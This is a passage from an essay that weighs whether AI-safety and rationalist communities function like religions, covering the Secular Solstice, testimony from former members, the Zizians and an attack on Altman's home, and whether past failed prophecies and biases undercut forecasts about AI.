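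Greg Epstein gives the basilisk far more weight. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, adapted from his book *Tech Agnostic*, he calls it "AI hell" and ranks it as larger and more influential than Way of the Future, a church that the engineer Anthony Levandowski registered for the worship of an AI god. Levandowski claimed a couple of thousand followers when he relaunched the church in 2023, whereas the basilisk has no congregation, and people can know the story or joke about it without believing it. Epstein anticipates this objection and answers it with the example of Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who regards the resurrection and the singularity as the same thing. But Cannon already had a religion, so he is poor evidence about people who say they have none.

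### The Secular Solstice

The rationalists' winter holiday supports Epstein's side much better. Raymond Arnold, a web developer who had gone from Catholicism to humanism, invented it in December 2011 with 19 friends in a New York apartment. He told Royster, in *At Bay Area’s Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday*, that rationalist ideas had "radically expanded my sense of how much sacredness I could feel", and he wanted a tradition to match. He now helps to run LessWrong and Lighthaven, and has seriously called himself a "village priest".

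On 6 December 2025 nearly 500 people filled a music hall in Berkeley for the local Solstice, with a band and a choir of 28. The guest list included researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The chandeliers dimmed as the songs and speeches grew sadder, until Arnold sat on the edge of the dark stage and said, his voice breaking, that he didn't think "we're gonna make it". Then the lights gradually came up. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, read a version of C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay on living under the threat of nuclear war, with AI in place of the bomb. Yudkowsky stood up in the audience to say that "going insane because the world is ending is a skill issue". The evening ended with a song about people leaving the Earth as the Sun dies.

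These communities have most of the features of a religion, if religion is defined by its function. One LessWrong user called Secular Solstice the most "Church Service shaped thing" they had seen outside a church. Others strongly dislike the comparison. When a Christian attendee suggested some changes in *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice*, a commenter replied that rejecting faith was "a defining feature of the community".

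The ritual probably does help people to keep going. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who attended and shares Arnold's pessimism, writes in *Little Echo* that an old football slogan, "I believe that we will win", kept coming back to him during the evening. It is harder to argue that the ritual produces the belief, because Arnold found the ideas before he wrote the songs. One of the choir's directors told Royster she was "not as doomy" as Arnold, even though she has helped with Solstice since 2015. Feedback that Arnold collected showed that a small minority had felt alienated or annoyed, and he said it would be unhealthy for AI pessimism to become the point of the event every year.

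Epstein is an unusual critic because he is a kind of secular priest himself. He trained as humanist clergy and serves as a chaplain to non-religious students at Harvard and MIT, where he has watched both movements grow over the last decade. He objects that this community, like cultish religions, makes people neglect present problems for "some fantastical future", not that it gives atheists a congregation. If the danger from AI is real, however, preparing for it is sensible, and Epstein cannot learn whether it is real by observing students.

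### What former members can tell us

Torres grew up evangelical, lost that faith and took up transhumanism, which they say filled "a religion-shaped hole". In the early 2010s they wrote about the future alongside some of transhumanism's best-known figures, and they now call themself an "ardent apostate".

Scholars of new religions have argued for decades about how far to trust former members' testimony. Thomas's *Insider Knowledge* describes a range of positions, with Bryan Wilson at one end and George Chryssides at the other. Wilson rejected the testimony because people who leave may invent an "atrocity story" to excuse having joined. Chryssides uses it and checks it against other sources. Kent and Swanson (2017) tested Wilson's view on two court cases between former members and their old groups. They found that most of what the former members said was credible, while current members often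 lied. In *Moving Out*, Chryssides adds that the angry ex-member who gives interviews is only one type. People who drift away rarely write about it.

Torres is a good witness to their own motives, at least as they now remember them, and to events that others can confirm, but not to other people's reasons for joining. Someone who came to AI safety from a computer science degree and had never lost a faith may not have needed a substitute for religion.

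Taylor's memories are useful because they are more specific. She says that around 2016 and 2017, people around her talked of needing to "modify our minds" for a special mission to save the world that almost nobody else could carry out. This is close to the small elect that Aron saw in communist militants. But Taylor does not conclude that the danger is imaginary. Neither does Zack M. Davis, a long-standing member turned critic, who says the community became a "doomsday cult" and adds that "doomsday is still real". If belonging were all that sustained the belief, Davis should have dropped it when he became so disillusioned with the group, though he did learn it there.

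### The conversation with Metz

Davis and Taylor said these things to Cade Metz, the reporter who wrote the Times article, at a meeting in October 2025 that also included Michael Vassar, a former head of Yudkowsky's institute. Davis had complained to Metz in August, in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, that the article pushed the religious angle too hard. In a long email later that month, Davis gave his best argument, which was that Ray Kurzweil fits the label "techno-religion" far better than Yudkowsky does, but Yudkowsky built a movement and Kurzweil didn't. Davis thinks this is because Yudkowsky's philosophy was credible to people who already knew science and technology.

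The point about fit is right, as the comparison of the two men's texts showed, but the explanation is less secure. Yudkowsky also gave his readers a forum, a novel and eventually a community, and a sociologist could credit those rather than his philosophy. Separating the two explanations would require a writer who had Yudkowsky's arguments but no community, or a community but not his arguments.

At the meeting Davis granted that the group is comparable to a religion "psychologically and sociologically", and that members' debates over what the *Sequences* really mean are religion-like. But a reader can check whether the text appeals to evidence or to revelation. Taylor made a similar contrast with Mormons, who in her view do not offer their doctrines for academic debate. Metz replied that the *Sequences* are almost mystical in places, and Taylor partly agreed. Metz also asked, fairly, why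 members constantly make the comparison with religion themselves but are furious when he prints it. Vassar spent most of the time attacking the Times for giving up on objectivity.

### Small groups and a firebomb

Metz asked why the community keeps producing extremists. Brennan's "Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?", published in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2025, takes up the question by looking at a handful of small groups with very strange beliefs. Part of Brennan's answer is that the *Sequences* seem to promise that better thinking will let a person change the world, which attracts people who want to be shown how. Groups went wrong when such people cut themselves off from everyone else and spent long hours analysing each other's minds.

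The worst case is the Zizians, a tiny group that had broken with the wider community. Duncan, in a hostile personal essay, says its members "have been linked to six deaths", though "linked" can mean many things. In 2025 prosecutors brought murder charges against people associated with the group over the deaths of a Border Patrol agent in Vermont and a landlord in California, but the charges alone do not establish guilt.

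Yudkowsky had offered a general explanation in his 2007 essay "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult", in which he argues that any group with an unusual goal, good or bad, will drift towards cultishness unless its members keep working against it. If he is right, a critic who finds such drift has learned something about how well the members resist it, but very little about the group's goal. The explanation is also awkward for him, because it implies that the rationalists sometimes failed to resist the drift.

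After the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man, who by May faced 13 felony charges, including attempted murder. He had called himself an "AI safetyist" on a podcast and cited Yudkowsky's influence. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. On the day of the attack, Marc Andreessen posted a picture of Charles Manson and wrote that the cult's preachers "bear moral and legal responsibility for violence committed by their followers".

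AI safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack. Yudkowsky did too, though he put some of the blame on the accelerationists. The comparison with Manson fails on the facts reported so far, because Manson directed his followers to kill and nobody has shown that anyone in AI safety directed this man. People who believe that a company is about to end the world have an unusually strong motive to stop it, and a few may turn to violence. The movement's writers would therefore have reason to be careful about what they say even if the movement had no rituals.

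### Who else is worried

Large majorities in surveys of effective altruists and LessWrong readers have long described themselves as atheist, agnostic or non-religious. Critics who see a substitute for religion and members who say they have no need of one both expect this result, so it does not settle their disagreement. A more useful survey would measure whether members are more likely than other graduates of their age to have lost a faith, as Torres and Arnold each did.

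Polls of the general public are more informative. "No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI" (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In one of them, a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Very few of these people can have attended a Solstice. Vassar told Metz that he and Yudkowsky had found cab drivers and shop workers more receptive to the argument than educated elites.

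People outside these communities also worry about AI, so membership cannot be the general explanation for the worry. Membership may still explain the strength of the worry, since telling a pollster that one is somewhat concerned is very different from expecting to die of AI within ten years and choosing a career accordingly. The public's fear is also not fully independent of the movement, because Yudkowsky has written a bestseller and campaigners are recruiting video makers to spread the message. Measuring the effect of membership would require comparing the forecasts of members and non-members who know equally much about AI.

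Nearly all the evidence from observation has the same gap. Barker points out that the media prefer the shocking to the ordinary, and a reporter covering Berkeley will go to the candlelit hall before the office where someone is debugging code. The people who attend Solstice are among the most committed, and the former members who speak are among the most aggrieved or the most thoughtful. The evidence also lacks a comparison group. Climate campaigners and the staff of young companies may be just as likely to marry colleagues, revere a founder and find it hard to quit. Lofland and Stark at least interviewed people who had taken an interest in the new faith but not joined. The equivalent here would be people who read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel as teenagers and enjoyed it, but never joined the community.

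## Whether failed prophecies count against forecasts about AI

Many people have predicted the end of the world or the start of a perfect one, and every predicted date so far has passed without either happening. Of the material critics use, this record comes closest to evidence that forecasts about AI are false, and not just religious in tone.

### The argument from past failures

In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, the LessWrong user taw made the argument using a method that rationalists often recommend, the "outside view". This means finding a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the present one, and basing the estimate on their outcomes. It guards against the overconfidence of people who reason only from the details of their own case. taw wrote that belief in the singularity belongs with all the other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, a huge class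 with a success rate of zero. taw said readers could accept a very low probability, find a class in which such things are likely, or explain why the outside view fails here and why people can somehow predict well without it.

The post doesn't list failed prophecies, but examples are easy to find. An essay from the Social Science Research Council discusses Simon bar Giora, a first-century rebel against Rome whose victories made him look like a possible messiah. The American followers of William Miller expected Christ to return in the 1840s. Believers in both cases found their arguments persuasive, so a present-day believer's feeling that the arguments are good this time is weak evidence that they are.

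Briggs (2022) made a similar case in *The AI messiah*, which was addressed to effective altruists. In his version, a man announces that God is coming, perhaps in 20 years and perhaps in 200. If humanity is ready, there will be heaven on earth. Otherwise, everyone will die. Briggs thinks most arguments for spending heavily on AI alignment have this form, and he gives arguments of this form almost no weight. He accepts that other people may have good evidence about AI itself, and says he wanted to point out the similarity more than to change anyone's mind.

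### Choosing the class

Yudkowsky replied to taw in the comments and then in a post of his own. He mainly objected that the choice of reference class decides the answer. He put taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that "the future will be just like the past", gave that class a success rate of zero too, and called trading classes in this way "Reference Class Tennis". If he had to choose a class, he would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human intelligence. Anyone who had predicted before either event that things would continue as before would have been badly wrong.

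He accepts the outside view when the past cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. They also told the researchers that they had finished similar work one day before the deadline in the past. Their record was a better guide than their plans because the same people were doing the same kind of task. Miller's followers and AI researchers have much less in common.

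Roko, the user behind the basilisk, pointed out that grouping cases by a visible feature helps predict outcomes only if the cases also share the hidden causes of those outcomes. Miller's prophecy failed because Christ did not come when Miller had predicted from his reading of the Bible. That failure has almost no bearing on whether engineers can build a machine that outthinks them, but it does show that people can become certain that a total transformation is near on very poor evidence. The record of failed prophecies should therefore lower our trust in believers' testimony much more than it lowers our estimate of the event's probability.

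The outside view has had long-range successes too. A commenter called Larks listed scares about coal in the 1890s, food in the 1960s and, later, oil. The economy kept growing at 2 or 3 per cent a year throughout these scares. Yudkowsky offered nuclear weapons, powered flight and the moon landing as counterexamples. Both picked their examples after the event, and another commenter sensibly asked for a dataset of old long-range forecasts about technology.

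Several readers offered the Industrial Revolution as a counterexample. It produced a new world, but taw was counting beliefs, so it is a success for the class only if somebody predicted it. One reader said that the early industrialists knew they were ending an era, but did not name any who had said so beforehand. The example is more useful for showing that the very low success rate of prophets is a poor estimate of how often the world is transformed, since enormous changes have happened anyway, mostly to people who did not see them coming.

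Predictions of extinction raise a further problem, because nobody would be here to count one that had come true. This makes past failures weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's forecast of extinction, but not against Kurzweil's forecast of paradise, since people could have lived to record a paradise.

### Two calculations with invented numbers

Suppose a critic lists 100 prophecies of a new world, all of which failed. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate a probability from a limited record. After *s* successes in *n* cases, it puts the chance of success in the next case at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is never exactly zero, even after a run of failures. Here it gives 1/102, or about 1 per cent.

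The rule assumes that the cases are independent and of the same kind, and taw conceded in the comments that real cases almost never are. Many of the prophecies on any Western list go back to the Book of Revelation. A reader of Briggs's post asked how many independent messianic stories there are, and suspected that Christianity had shaped most of the others. If the 100 failures amount to only ten independent ones, the estimate rises to 1/12, or about 8 per cent.

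The other calculation starts with someone who has studied the arguments about AI and gives a particular forecast a 20 per cent chance of being true, before considering that it sounds religious. Suppose that 90 per cent of false forecasts and 60 per cent of true ones sound religious. Out of 1,000 such forecasts, 200 are true, and 120 of these sound religious. The other 800 are false, and 720 of these sound religious. So 120 of the 840 forecasts that sound religious are true, and the probability falls from 20 per cent to about 14.

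To lower the estimate from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, religious features would have to be about 25 times as common in false alarms as in true ones. That is hard to believe, because a true forecast of vast change would also sound apocalyptic. It would have to say that the familiar world was ending, and probably only a few people would see it early. One of Briggs's critics imagined a physicist in 1942 warning that atomic weapons were coming and might wipe out humanity. That warning promises no salvation, but it has several of Cohn's other marks of a millenarian belief, and it would have deserved attention. If true forecasts sound religious as often as false ones, the likeness should not change the estimate. It also should not change the estimate if the person had already allowed for past false alarms in arriving at 20 per cent, because adjusting again would count the same evidence twice.

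### Motives and biases

Critics often move from the record of failed prophecies to why people believe forecasts about AI. Someone who is afraid of dying may want the singularity to come, and someone whose friends all expect a catastrophe may find it awkward to disagree. It would be a genetic fallacy to conclude from these motives that the forecasts are false.

A speaker's motive is still a good reason to check a claim. If a man selling a house says the roof is sound, his interest in the sale does not make the roof leak, but a sensible buyer has a surveyor inspect it. After the inspection, the seller's motives no longer matter. People who cannot assess the technical arguments about AI are like a buyer without a surveyor, and they are right to discount what interested parties tell them. They should do so on all sides, including when the speakers are engineers who own shares whose value depends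 on AI being safe.

In *Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats*, a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the sociologist James Hughes describes four biases to look for: utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, the fatalistic belief that nothing people do will matter, and the messianic belief that one person, group or project has a unique role in saving the world. He adds that an assessment can look like any of these and still be right. Great fear was reasonable during the Cuban missile crisis, for example.

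Hughes thinks all four biases lead people to underrate ordinary politics, so he recommends asking how collective action and government policy could change the outcome. Kurzweil does badly on this test because he insists that technological progress has continued unhindered through wars, plagues and depressions. Yudkowsky does better now that he is asking for laws and treaties. The colleagues Jessica Taylor remembers, who believed they had a special mission that almost nobody else could carry out, were a clear case of the messianic bias. A company that believes it must build AGI first, because only it can be trusted to, is at risk of the same bias.

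Hughes also discusses the Y2K problem. In the late 1990s many people expected computers to fail on 1 January 2000 because old software stored years as two digits. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and new equipment, some Americans bought generators and guns, and the day passed quietly. Many analysts think the repairs prevented serious failures, though others dispute how much of the work was necessary. A warning that people act on can look exactly like a false alarm afterwards, so some predictions that critics list as failed prophecies may not belong on the list.

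People can also worry too little. In work published twelve years before the covid pandemic, Hughes wrote that fear of bioterrorism had arguably distorted American health policy after 2001, but that governments had perhaps not had enough "apocalyptic anxiety" about new infectious diseases.

### Do forecasters expect AI just in time?

If hope of escaping death drives these forecasts, people should tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their lives. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. Pattie Maes of MIT had collected public predictions of mind uploading and found that each person expected it around the time they would turn seventy. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* says that nobody kept her data.

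Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested whether people tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, assembled by researchers at Yudkowsky's own institute. Of these, 95 gave a timeline, and Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of those. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which is about the share that would result if predictions were scattered evenly over half a century.

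AI Impacts later used the same collection to test whether older people expected AI much sooner than younger ones, as the law implies. The correlation between age and predicted time to AI was −0.017, or practically zero. AI Impacts concluded that the law probably does not hold for human-level AI, but might still hold for uploading and the singularity, which would save people from death more directly. That would fit Geraci's reading of Kurzweil. The test also cannot detect a weaker kind of wishful thinking, in which people place AI anywhere within their lifetimes. Kelly found in a small search that many did. Neither kind of wishful thinking is a good explanation for the views of forecasters who expect AI to kill them.

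Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away, which is close enough to make the work seem important but too far off for the forecaster to be proved wrong soon. About a third of the predictions they classed as expert put AI 16 to 25 years away. They also reported that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, but this result came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had instead used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, so some people, including Kurzweil and Moravec, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post of the same title and said that publishing the data had allowed the error to be found. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) nevertheless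 repeats the faulty result.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by group. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54 per cent of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent among other AI researchers. The data are sparse, and the gap could mean that working on AGI makes people optimistic or that optimists choose to work on it. Either way, a survey of people who work on AGI will probably give earlier dates than a survey of the whole field. The mistake does not affect the test of lifetimes.

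### When the date passes

Critics who expect AI forecasters to cling to their beliefs after a missed date usually have in mind *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The book describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and told her followers that flying saucers would rescue them first. According to the book, the group avoided publicity until the prophecy failed, then eagerly sought converts. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people whose beliefs conflict with the facts try to relieve the discomfort, in this case by persuading others.

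Kelly (2025) argues from newly opened archives in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* that this is largely untrue. (Thomas Kelly is an independent scholar, not the Kelly of the Maes-Garreau law.) Martin's followers had been recruiting for months through magazines, letters and talks with visitors. The psychologists interpreted very similar events in opposite ways. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a cemetery salesman, and they counted this as part of a period with little recruiting. When she lectured an Air Force sergeant for about as long on 18 December, they presented it as a sign of new zeal. After the flood failed to come, Martin recanted and the group soon broke up.

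The researchers had also interfered. Riecken let the group believe that he was a spiritual authority called Brother Henry. On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, then came back and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin then wrote the message saying that the group's goodness had saved the world. The book presents this message as the believers' own way of coping.

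Kelly adds that later studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i sect and the Jehovah's Witnesses mostly failed to find the surge in recruiting that Festinger predicted. He thinks failed prophecies often destroy groups, and that scholars have missed this because the survivors are easier to study. Some groups do survive, as the Jehovah's Witnesses have after several failed dates. But there is no reliable rule that believers grow more fervent when they are wrong, so critics cannot assume that AI forecasters will. Yudkowsky had also relied on *When Prophecy Fails*, in an essay on how groups become more extreme.

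At least one forecast of the singularity has missed its date. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected machines more intelligent than humans within thirty years, but none existed by the end of 2023.

More recent forecasters often publish revisions to their dates before those dates arrive. The reference list of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) includes several such updates. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report in 2020 that put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050, and two years later she moved her own estimate to about 2040. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues in April 2025, had AI automating the work of programmers in early 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. In December 2025 they released a new model that put the automation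 of coding several years later.

Revision alone does not distinguish a forecaster from a prophet, because Miller's followers also moved the Second Coming, from the spring of 1844 to that October. But they did so after the first date had passed, and with no new evidence about when Christ would come. Cotra and Kokotajlo changed their estimates before any deadline had passed, in opposite directions, and explained which of their assumptions had changed. They also gave probabilities, which is more honest but makes their forecasts harder to test. Someone who gives AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2030 will not be proved wrong if it fails to appear, and it would take a long series of such forecasts to show whether the percentages are reliable.

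### Claims that can be checked on the way

A forecast about the end of the world is much easier to judge if it also implies something about next year. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR reported in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026) that time horizons on its mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

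If that rate continued for another year, the horizon would grow about tenfold, to roughly 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. METR would probably notice a stall in progress within months.

An early check is useful only to people who heed it. Martin's circle had one when a message published in May 1954 promised that aliens would land in large numbers that summer. None did, but her followers still gathered in December to wait for the saucers. An AI forecaster would make the same mistake by keeping the same date through a two-year stall, as would a sceptic who kept saying that progress had stopped while the horizon doubled three times a year.

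So far the measurements support the people who predicted rapid gains in capability, but they do not by themselves show that extinction or utopia will follow. Both outcomes depend on further conditions that METR's tasks do not test. To kill everyone, AI would also have to act against human interests, and people would have to fail to notice or fail to stop it. Utopia would require AI to cure diseases as well as write software, and somebody would have to share out the wealth.
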